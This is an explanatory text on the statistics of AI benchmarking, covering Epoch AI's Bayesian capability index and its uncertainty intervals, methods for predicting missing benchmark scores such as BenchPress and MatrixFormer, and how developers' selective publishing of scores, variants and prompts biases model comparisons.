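The ECI still uses the same formula, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a different way of estimating the unknowns in it. The earlier version used least squares, which produces one best value for each unknown. The new version is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to work out how plausible each one is, which gives a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope.

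The index now covers 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 use scores reported by developers, and most are older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different effort settings or hosting services, the index keeps the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it slightly favours models with many runs. If a model has five runs that differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

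A model enters the fit only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing and faulty questions. This keeps out models that have only weak links to the rest, like Q with its 2%. A model with twenty scores of 95% would not qualify. Models that do qualify keep all their scores, including those near 0% and 100%. Scores below 0.1% are set to 0.1% and scores above 99.9% are set to 99.9%, which also gives perfect scores a finite logit.

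**Allowing for noise.** The formula gives an expected score, μ, and the actual score will differ from it somewhat. Epoch AI describes these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its spread depends on the expected score and on a noise level *s*, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark:

standard deviation = 2*s*√(μ(1 − μ))

With a noise level of 0.1, a model expected to score 50% will typically score within 10 points of that, and one expected to score 90% will typically score within 6 points. For an expected score μ and noise level *s*, the beta distribution has parameters μ*k* and (1 − μ)*k*, where *k* = (1 − 4*s*²)/(4*s*²). When *s* = 0.1, *k* is 24, so an expected score of 90% gives Beta(21.6, 2.4).

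This is as much noise as in a test of 25 independent questions. Most benchmarks have more questions than that, but the noise level also has to cover differences in harness and each model's particular strengths. Noisier benchmarks count for less. Doubling *s* quadruples the variance, which cuts the weight of a benchmark's scores to roughly a quarter. The least-squares fit, by contrast, gave a 10-point miss the same weight on every benchmark and at every score.

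A prior describes which values are plausible before the scores are considered. The priors here apply to a temporary "raw" scale.

| Unknown | Prior | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability C | Uniform(−50, 50) | All values in a wide range are equally plausible |
| Difficulty D | Uniform(−50, 50), with a sum of 0 across benchmarks | The same, and the sum fixes the shift |
| Slope α | LogNormal(0, τ), with a geometric mean of 1 | Always positive, and the mean fixes the stretch |
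| Spread of the slopes, τ | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | Most slopes are probably within a factor of two of the typical one |
| Noise *s* | LogNormal(ln *s*₀, υ), cut off at 0.5 | Differs between benchmarks |
| Typical noise, *s*₀ | LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5) | Probably around 10 points |
| Spread of the noise, υ | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | Benchmarks may differ considerably |

The priors on capability and difficulty are flat, so the data almost entirely determine those values. The priors on slope and noise affect the estimates more because the benchmarks share them. A benchmark with many scores gets the slope that fits them best, while one with few scores gets a slope close to that of the typical benchmark. This protects the index from wild estimates but may be wrong for an unusual test. The slope also has to be positive, so if stronger models do worse on a test, the fit can only treat that test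 as flat and noisy.

**Drawing samples.** A computer program then draws thousands of sets of values, with more plausible sets drawn more often. Each set has a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. The program first makes a short pilot run to estimate how the values vary together, which speeds up the main run without changing the results. It then makes 1,000 draws in each of four separate chains. Epoch AI accepts the fit only if the chains agree closely and contain enough independent draws. Otherwise the program runs again for longer.

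**Converting to the ECI.** In each draw, the program shifts and stretches all the values to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These are some of the values that Epoch AI published in summer 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 |
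| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The anchors have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Any error in their scores shows up in the other models' intervals. A model close to an anchor, such as GPT-5.1, can have a narrow interval. Intervals are wider for models further from the anchors, partly because an error in the distance between the anchors stretches or shrinks the scale beyond them.

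Claude Fable 5 is only 0.9 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the order of the two is uncertain. Counting the draws in which Fable 5 comes out ahead is a better measure of that uncertainty than the overlap alone, because the two models share some errors.

The intervals also don't account for error in the formula or the choice of benchmarks, both of which can change. Between the older version of the index and the 2026 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from at most 142.5 to 146.9, Claude Opus 4.1 from 140.6 to 144.4, and o3 from 144.3 to 147.1, though the models themselves had not changed. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly when new data arrive, but these shifts were larger than that. In all three cases, the old value lies below the entire new 90% interval. An analyst should therefore only subtract values taken from the same version of the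 index.

### Equal difficulty, different slopes

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

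A model that goes from 145 to 150 on the common scale should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. Both gains reflect the same increase in general capability, although the raw scores alone could suggest that the model improved far more at puzzles than at machine learning. Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as a measure of how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can soon do most of the others, so the curve is steep.

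Steep benchmarks measure more precisely, but only over a short range. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 3 percentage points corresponds to about 0.6 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on the shallower WeirdML. But a model with an ECI of 165 is expected to score 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML, so WeirdML still has some room to tell stronger models apart. A scale that covers many years needs steep tests for precision and shallow ones to connect distant generations.

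### Guessing and faulty questions

The formula assumes that a very weak model scores 0% and a very strong one 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing already gives 25%. On a test with errors in its answer key, even a perfect model can't reach 100%. The ECI handles both problems by rescaling the scores before the fit:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

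After correcting for guessing, a score of 40% on a four-option test becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20%. With a slope of 0.1, skipping this correction would overstate the model's capability relative to the test by about 10 points.

Faulty questions can matter just as much. Epoch AI reports that reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and in 40% of those in Tier 4. If the faulty problems can't be scored as correct, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 is 57%, and GPT-5's score of 27% is 47% of that maximum. The benchmark then looks much easier, and the best models look much closer to mastering it. This correction requires knowing the error rate, and most benchmarks haven't been reviewed as thoroughly.

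Some models score below the guessing floor, mainly because they fail to follow instructions. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for an early Mistral model, because neither gave its answers in the required format. After rescaling, 15% becomes −13%, which the fit has to treat as almost zero. The rule about four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 limits the effect of such results, since a model can't enter the index on them alone.

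An analyst who has models' answers to individual questions can build the floor into the formula. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* sets the floor to 1/*k* for a question with *k* options and to 0 for a free-response question. This suits benchmarks that mix the two types, where a single floor for the whole test would only be an average.

### New benchmarks that look too hard

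When a new benchmark comes out, even the best models often score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests, because nearly all the scores are on the flat lower part of the S-curve. The table compares two possible descriptions of a new test and the scores each predicts.

| Model's capability | Slope 0.1, difficulty 189 | Slope 0.2, difficulty 175 |
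|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 155 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 160 | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| 175 | 20% | 50% |

For models up to 160, the predicted scores differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. But the two difficulties are 14 points apart on the scale, and a future model at 175 would score 20% under one description and 50% under the other. The test's difficulty can't be determined from the scores until some models do reasonably well on it.

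Requiring four middling scores doesn't solve this, because the requirement applies to models rather than benchmarks, so a benchmark on which every model does badly can still enter the fit. The shared prior helps a little by making extreme slopes less likely. Even so, the first model to do well on such a benchmark may get too much credit, and its ECI may fall later when other models catch up and the estimated difficulty comes down.

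### Counting the same test twice

The fit treats every benchmark as a separate piece of evidence, whatever its size. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives it about twice the weight, although the questions and answers are the same. Suppose three equally precise benchmarks put a model at 150, 150 and 156, for an average of 152. If the third is split into two benchmarks that each still point to 156, the average rises to 153. The model's interval also gets narrower, even though there is no new data.

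Estimating the noise for each benchmark doesn't prevent this. A model that is unusually good at one half of a test will probably be unusually good at the other half too, but the fit treats the two results as independent. The current list has several related pairs, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and two parts of FrontierMath. The newer or higher-level tests are usually harder and add information about stronger models, but the skills tested still count for more than they would if the makers had published a single benchmark. Epoch AI removes one obvious overlap by leaving out a model's score on the first version of a FrontierMath benchmark if the model also has a score on the second.

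Ho and colleagues recommend fitting individual questions as a next step, so that splitting a benchmark into parts wouldn't change its total weight. But a benchmark with 16,000 questions, such as MMLU, would then far outweigh one with 70 tasks unless the analyst chose weights by hand. Fitting individual questions would also shrink the score matrix, because many benchmarks publish only overall scores.

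## Can missing scores be predicted from the ones that exist?

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can already predict missing scores. A model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI, even if nobody has run that test on it. Matrix completion is a more general method. It assumes that a few hidden factors produce most of the scores in the matrix, and it can describe each model with two or more numbers, whereas the ECI uses one. If the assumption holds, the known scores narrowly constrain the missing ones. Streaming services use matrix completion to predict how a viewer would rate a film from that viewer's other ratings.

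### One gap, with one factor and with two

Suppose we have scores for three models on three benchmarks, except that nobody has run model C on coding. Each entry is the model's logit minus an older reference model's logit on the same benchmark.

| | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.5 | ? |

With one factor, each entry is the model's strength multiplied by the benchmark's sensitivity to strength, so every row is a multiple of every other row. C's maths and science entries are 1.5 times B's, so its coding entry is 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. Those two entries are also three times A's, which gives the same answer. If the reference model scored 12% on coding, a logit of −2, then C's logit is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and its predicted score is 38%.

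Now suppose the scores had come out differently.

| | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | ? |

A single factor no longer works, because C is 1.5 times as strong as B in maths but twice as strong in science, and comparing C with A gives other ratios. Depending on the ratio chosen, C's coding entry could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.

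With two factors, each entry is the sum of two such products, and each row can be a mixture of two others. C's maths and science entries are exactly A's plus B's, so its coding entry should be 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, which gives a predicted score of 73%. The second factor accounts for A being relatively good at coding and B at maths.

Adding factors leaves fewer known entries to check the fit against. A table of *M* models and *B* benchmarks with *R* factors has *R*(*M* + *B* − *R*) free numbers. A three-by-three table therefore has five with one factor and eight with two. Since eight entries are known, the one-factor version leaves three for checking the fit and the two-factor version leaves none. Small errors in the known entries also grow in the predictions. If C's science entry had been 1.9 instead of 2.0, its predicted coding entry would have been 2.7 and its predicted score 67%.

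### The BenchPress matrix

BenchPress applies this idea to real models. To build its matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few prominent models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected every score in their official documents. Those documents usually list competitors' scores too, so the researchers looked up each newly mentioned model until no new names appeared. They then filled some gaps from six public leaderboards. By May 2026 the table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Their cleaning rules reduced it to the 84 models and 133 benchmarks mentioned earlier, with 2,604 scores.

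Dropping sparse rows and columns makes prediction somewhat easier. BenchPress had a median error of 4.92 points on the unfiltered merged table, 4.63 on the filtered table the researchers chose, and 3.83 under one of the stricter filters they tried. The method is therefore least accurate when the most scores are missing.

### Why two factors?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two tests to choose the number of factors. In the first, they hid some known scores, predicted them with different numbers of factors and compared the errors. Two factors gave the lowest error. In the second, they checked whether the method was just copying scores from a close relative of each model. They removed the newest 17 models from the matrix and predicted each one separately, using older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two factors were still best on the logit scale, but one, two and three factors did about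 equally well on raw percentages.

The second test used blocks of the matrix with no gaps. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, one factor explained 90.4% of the variation between models and two explained 97.6%. In a block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, the figures were 78.2% and 91.2%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks had 13 but covered only six models, and six models can differ in at most five independent ways.

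The first test shows how many factors the available scores can determine, but neither test shows that AI models have only two kinds of ability. A two-factor model has 2 × (84 + 133 − 2) = 430 free parameters, with about six known scores for each, and every further factor adds roughly 210 parameters. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) calls an earlier BenchPress matrix "estimation-limited" because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations between them well. In three other matrices that Smola assembled, explaining 90% of the variation took two factors for the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for a set of text-embedding tasks and eight for a mixture of nine leaderboards.

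In the BenchPress matrix, the first factor follows general capability, and the second mostly separates benchmarks by subject.

### Alternating least squares

BenchPress first converts percentages to logits and then standardizes each benchmark, so that its known scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, the prediction for a model on a benchmark is:

prediction = model's average + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

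The model's average covers its known scores. The two *u* values belong to the model and the two *v* values to the benchmark. Together they adjust the average for the way this kind of model does on this kind of test. (The paper's formula also has terms for the overall level and for each benchmark's average, but standardization makes both zero.) The program looks for the values that minimize

sum of (actual − prediction)² over the known cells + 0.1 × (sum of all *u*² and *v*²)

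The second part is a penalty that keeps the adjustments small unless the scores clearly call for them.

Solving for all the values at once is hard because the *u*s and *v*s multiply each other. But if either set is fixed, finding the other is an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution. The program therefore alternates between the two until the values settle, which gives the method its name. It does this from ten random starting points, averages the results, and converts the predictions back to the original scales.

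One step is easy to do by hand with a single factor. Suppose a model averages 1.2 over two known scores. It is 0.3 above that average on a benchmark with *v* = 1.0 and 0.3 below it on one with *v* = −0.5. Then

*u* = (1.0 × 0.3 + (−0.5) × (−0.3)) / (1.0² + 0.5² + 0.1) = 0.45 / 1.35 ≈ 0.33

On a third benchmark with *v* = 0.9, the adjustment is 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.3, and the predicted score is 1.5 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. Without the penalty, *u* would have been 0.36.

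### How accurate are the predictions?

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores at random and predicted them from all the remaining scores. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 when guessing each benchmark's average and 5.2 when using raw percentages instead of logits. With an August 2026 version of the matrix, which covers 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error fell to 4.43.

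They also tried 83 other combinations of score scale and prediction method. Some regression methods were about as accurate, but they left roughly a fifth of the cells blank for lack of data. GPT-5.5 was also about as accurate. Given the scores of the five most similar models, it had a median error of 4.7 points with model and benchmark names hidden. The error fell to 3.5 points when the names were included, possibly because GPT-5.5 had memorized some published results.

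For a buyer or developer who can afford only a few tests, the best five for predicting scores were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points across the whole matrix. Five cheaper tests had a median error of 4.55 points.

These two figures look better than they should because they count the known scores on the five tests as predictions with zero error. These known scores could make up as much as 16% of the matrix. In that case, only about 40% of the real predictions would be within 3.93 points of the actual score, and the true median error would be higher. The researchers also measured the error on the same matrix they used to choose the five tests, and they warn against treating the set as permanent.

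The test on new models also counts known scores as perfect predictions, which lowers the reported error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models released between January and November 2025, using only the models that came before each one and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But a model needed only 21 scores to be included, so ten known scores could be almost half of its total. With ten known, the reported error was 0.5 points for Grok 3 Beta, which had 21 scores, and between 4.2 and 5.7 for the three models with more than 60 scores, where counting the known ones matters much less. Knowing five to ten scores does help a lot, but 2.57 points understates the error.

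Ranking models takes less precision than predicting their scores. BenchPress was tested on pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores predicted. It put the models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, 88.0% when the gap was at least two points, and 83.8% across all pairs. These are medians across benchmarks, but treating them as simple averages suggests that the order would be right only roughly 56% of the time when the gap is under five points, which is hardly better than chance. Of the models that belonged in the top tenth on a benchmark, BenchPress placed 72.4% there.

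### Prediction intervals

BenchPress has a second model that estimates the likely size of each prediction's error, because an analyst can't judge how far to trust a particular prediction from the median error. This estimate is based on how much the predictions from several methods differ, how many scores are known for the AI model and the benchmark, and how closely other models and benchmarks resemble them.

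The program turns this error estimate into an interval by checking it against hidden scores whose true values are known. It divides each actual error by its estimated size and finds the ratio that 90% of cases stay below. If that ratio is 2.7, a new prediction of 60% with an estimated error of 5 points has an interval of 60 ± 2.7 × 5, or 46.5% to 73.5%.

The interval width in this example is realistic, since the 90% intervals are about 27 points wide and even the 80% intervals are almost 20. On most benchmarks, the scores of most leading models would fit inside a single interval. The error estimates are still useful for sorting predictions, because the median error was only 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated errors.

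New benchmarks have the widest prediction intervals. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied the number of models with known scores on a benchmark. The typical 80% interval was 32 points wide with five models and 23 points wide with 20.

### Where prediction fails

Some models are about 40 times harder to predict than others. Errors are larger for models with few known scores, weaker models, and models with no close match in the matrix. Benchmarks are harder to predict when their scores are widely spread, few models have been tested on them, or no other benchmark correlates strongly with them. For example, MRCR v1, a test of finding information in long texts, has a correlation of only 0.68 with its closest match, compared with 0.97 for the typical benchmark.

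A high correlation can also mislead. GDPval, which tests professional tasks, and WideSearch, which tests web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have scores on both. All five are frontier models, and the stronger ones scored higher on both. With so few models, almost any two benchmarks would appear to measure the same thing.

Scores are hardest to predict for a model stronger than any other in the matrix, which is often the one people most want to know about. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks for a related task, predicting a model's overall score on a benchmark from a sample of the benchmark's questions. All the methods relied on similarity between models, and their accuracy fell markedly for models stronger than those used to fit them. BenchPress has a similar weakness. It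 predicted scores for the newest third of models better when it learned from the middle third than when it learned from the oldest.

More elaborate methods don't necessarily help. Smola found that matrix completion was not significantly better than a simple predictor that uses only the correlations between benchmarks. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 and a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one, the simple predictor puts it 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 standard deviations above average on the other. It combines several known scores in a similar way. The study used 11 matrices, so the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one collection.

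### Ranks instead of scores

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method that produces a single ranking of language systems without predicting their missing scores. The method uses only the order of the systems on each test, so it can combine percentages with measures on different scales.

A system with no result on a test could have finished anywhere, so the method considers every possible position. If A beat B and nobody tested C, there are three possible orders: CAB, ACB and ABC. A beats C in two and B beats C in one. In general, the system ranked *r*-th of *n* tested systems beats an untested one in (*n* + 1 − *r*)/(*n* + 1) of the possible orders. Each system then gets a point for every rival it beats, or a fraction of a point where the outcome is unknown, and its total, called a Borda count, decides its final ranking.

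Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random from four collections of language tests and checked how much the final ranking changed. Their method produced more stable rankings than averaging the scores did, especially when between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and the method has a serious drawback for frontier models because it treats an untested model as an average one.

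Suppose M comes first and N second among six models on one test. On a second test, N comes first of five, and nobody has run M. M gets 5 points on the first test and an expected 2.5 on the second, while N gets 4 and 4.8. N ranks higher, with 8.8 points to M's 7.5, even though M scored higher on the only test with results for both. BenchPress would use M's result on the first test to predict its result on the second, which is more sensible when the benchmarks are correlated.

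### A network trained to fill gaps

MatrixFormer, a neural network released in October 2026, fills every gap in a real table in one pass, without first being fitted to that table. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. They trained it on more than a million artificial tables with known answers. These tables varied in their number of factors and pattern of gaps, and in some of them the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. MatrixFormer has performed well on film ratings and economic data.

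Saha and colleagues tested it on four score matrices against Smola's simple predictor. For each model left out of the matrix, they revealed its available scores on 15 tests and predicted the others. They measured errors in standard deviations of the benchmark, so these errors can't be compared with BenchPress's, which are in points.

| Matrix | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Simple predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
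| MMLU subjects, 5,452 models | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks, 263 models | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine leaderboards, 118 models | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress matrix, 83 models | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse matrices, the ones that resemble developers' reports. On the BenchPress matrix, the simple predictor was about as inaccurate as guessing each benchmark's average, and MatrixFormer improved on that guess by roughly a quarter. The errors were large partly because many models had no score on some of the 15 chosen tests, which gave the predictors less data. Saha and colleagues did not compare MatrixFormer with BenchPress's own prediction method, so it is unclear which an analyst should prefer.

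### When is a predicted score useful?

Predictions are good enough for decisions where an error of several points is acceptable. Some evaluations cost thousands of dollars and take days, so a developer comparing many versions of a model can use predictions to choose which ones to test in full. An analyst can also compare predictions with published scores to find results worth checking. A score 20 points above its prediction might come from an unusual harness, contamination or a real strength.

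Predictions are much less useful for deciding which of two leading models is better. If two predicted scores each have a median error of 4.6 points and the errors are independent, the gap between the scores has a median error of about 6.5 points. That is as large as Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, according to Anthropic's figures.

A filled cell also adds no new evidence, because it is calculated from existing scores. The BenchPress matrix has 8,568 empty cells, more than three times the number of known ones. Fitting a capability scale after filling them all would give very narrow uncertainty intervals, based mostly on the predictor's own output. A trend line through predicted scores would reproduce whatever pattern was built into the predictor. Filling gaps is reasonable when the purpose is to average every model over the same tests, so that none benefits from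 having been tested on easier ones, but the average has to include the uncertainty of each prediction.

All the scores hidden in these tests had been published. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented in their matrix, whereas the usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that gaps occur at random. They also tried BenchPress on results from HELM, a Stanford University project that runs its own tests, and the median error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median. This shows that the method also works on scores that developers did not select, but it doesn't show what the blanks in developers' own tables contain. If developers tend to withhold poor results, predictions for those blanks will be too high, and the error measured on published scores will not reflect this. Checking would require running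 a sample of the missing tests.

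## What happens when developers choose which scores to publish?

Statisticians sort missing scores into three kinds, according to why they are missing. Scores are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the models or the tests, as when a server failure wipes out a few runs. They are *missing at random*, a misleading name, if the gaps depend only on things the analyst already knows. For example, an evaluator might skip a hard mathematics test for models that did badly on an easier one whose scores are in the matrix. Scores are *missing not at random* if their absence depends on the scores themselves, even after allowing for everything else in the matrix. This happens when a developer runs a coding test, gets a worse result than the model's other scores would suggest, and leaves it out of the announcement.

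IRT scales cope with the first two kinds, because they allow for the difficulty of the tests that each model took. To see why the third is different, split the probability of finding a particular score in print into two factors:

P(score and publication) = P(score) × P(publication | score)

An IRT fit uses only the first factor. Leaving out the second doesn't change which capability fits best if publication depends only on known facts, such as the model's release date. But if developers are less likely to publish low scores, the omission biases the result. The fit counts a model's lucky results and special strengths as general capability. It may also underestimate a test's difficulty because low scores are missing, which lowers the estimates for other models that took the test.

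Matrix completion has the same weakness. Smola, for example, states that the method it uses to fit sparse matrices assumes scores are missing at random.

### How large is the bias?

Suppose a model's expected score is 50% on each of ten equally hard benchmarks, and its actual scores deviate from that independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer publishes the best five. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the best five of ten are on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 standard deviations above the expected score. The average of these is 0.74, so:

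bias = 0.74 × 5 ≈ 3.7 percentage points

On a capability scale with a slope of 0.1, one extra point of capability raises a score near 50% by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percentage points. The model therefore appears 3.7 / 2.5 ≈ 1.5 scale points more capable than it is, which is larger than Claude Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on the ECI.

Suppose the developer's previous model was equally capable, but the developer published all ten of its scores. The family then appears to have gained 1.5 scale points, although it made no progress. If the developer had published the best five scores both times, the two errors would have cancelled out. A trend becomes distorted when the developer changes how selectively it publishes scores.

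The two models that anchor the ECI are 20 points and about 14 months apart, so an error of 1.5 points equals roughly a month of progress. That matters little over several years, but it could be a large part of the apparent gain between two models released a few months apart.

The bias falls to about 1.6 percentage points if the developer drops only the two worst results. It grows if models have more uneven strengths. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted was typically off by about 10 points, and deviations of that size would double the bias to 7.4 points.

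If the developer runs 100 tests and publishes the best 50, the bias is still 4.0 points. The published scores vary less than the full set, so an analyst would calculate a standard error of only about 0.4 points for an average that is 4 points too high.

Repeating a test removes deviations caused by luck, but not those caused by real strengths. Every published score can therefore be correct and reproducible while the selection as a whole still misleads. Developers can pass a check like Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores and still give too favourable a picture.

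### Choosing the benchmarks

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the model two months behind the frontier on the developer's tests and eight months behind on its own, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. The agency had committed itself to its set of tests in advance. These are its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
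|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

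DeepSeek leads by an average of 1.8 points on the five mathematics and science tests but trails by an average of 13 points on the other four. A developer could publish only one of these groups, and every score would still be accurate.

Selective publication accounts for only part of the six-month difference between the two estimates. DeepSeek could not have reported PortBench, because CAISI built that test and keeps it private. Developers may also train their models more heavily for the skills that popular public tests measure. CAISI's weighting affects its estimate too. It gives each of five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test of the nine, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together.

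A missing result isn't always a bad one either. Z.ai published no cybersecurity scores for GLM-5.2, but when CAISI ran such tests, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so cybersecurity was one of its better areas.

### Choosing the variant or setting

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best one's score. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, which rates models by having users vote between anonymous answers from two of them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. By collecting comparisons from the site, they found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama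 4, and that Google had tested ten. Providers could withdraw a variant without its score becoming public. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then released one that ranked second.

The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

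The expected gain from picking the highest-rated of *N* equally good variants is 0.56σ for two variants, 1.54σ for ten, 1.87σ for 20 and 2.25σ for 50, where σ is the standard deviation of their ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated this process, but they give the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which can't both be right for the same σ.

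In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's σ arbitrarily. LMArena calculated that the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. A rough check supports the 11-point figure. If a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, as in chess, 3,000 votes against equal opponents give a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high, or about 25 points too high with 1,000 votes each.

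LMArena also pointed out, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose the higher of two statistically indistinguishable scores benefits from this noise.

LMArena argues that if the variants really differ, a good benchmark should help developers find the best one. That is reasonable, and new votes will confirm the winner's rating if its advantage is real. But the rating is then a weaker measure of the model family's general capability, because the developer has chosen the variant that appeals most to the site's voters. In one such case, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison was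 disappointed that LMArena's first reaction to the paper skipped over vendors testing dozens of models and publishing only the best score.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 30, 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If they release one, its score remains preliminary until it receives enough new votes. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one tested. Nobody can stop tests of a public model once they begin. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the released model's score, but there is still no public record of the rejected variants. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example,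 three private variants at a time.

The choice of prompt can have a similar effect. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, using a prompt that made it reason step by step, and compared it with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, and its lead over Claude 3 Opus shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that most published scores for text-embedding models were above the median score across a range of prompts. It adds that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

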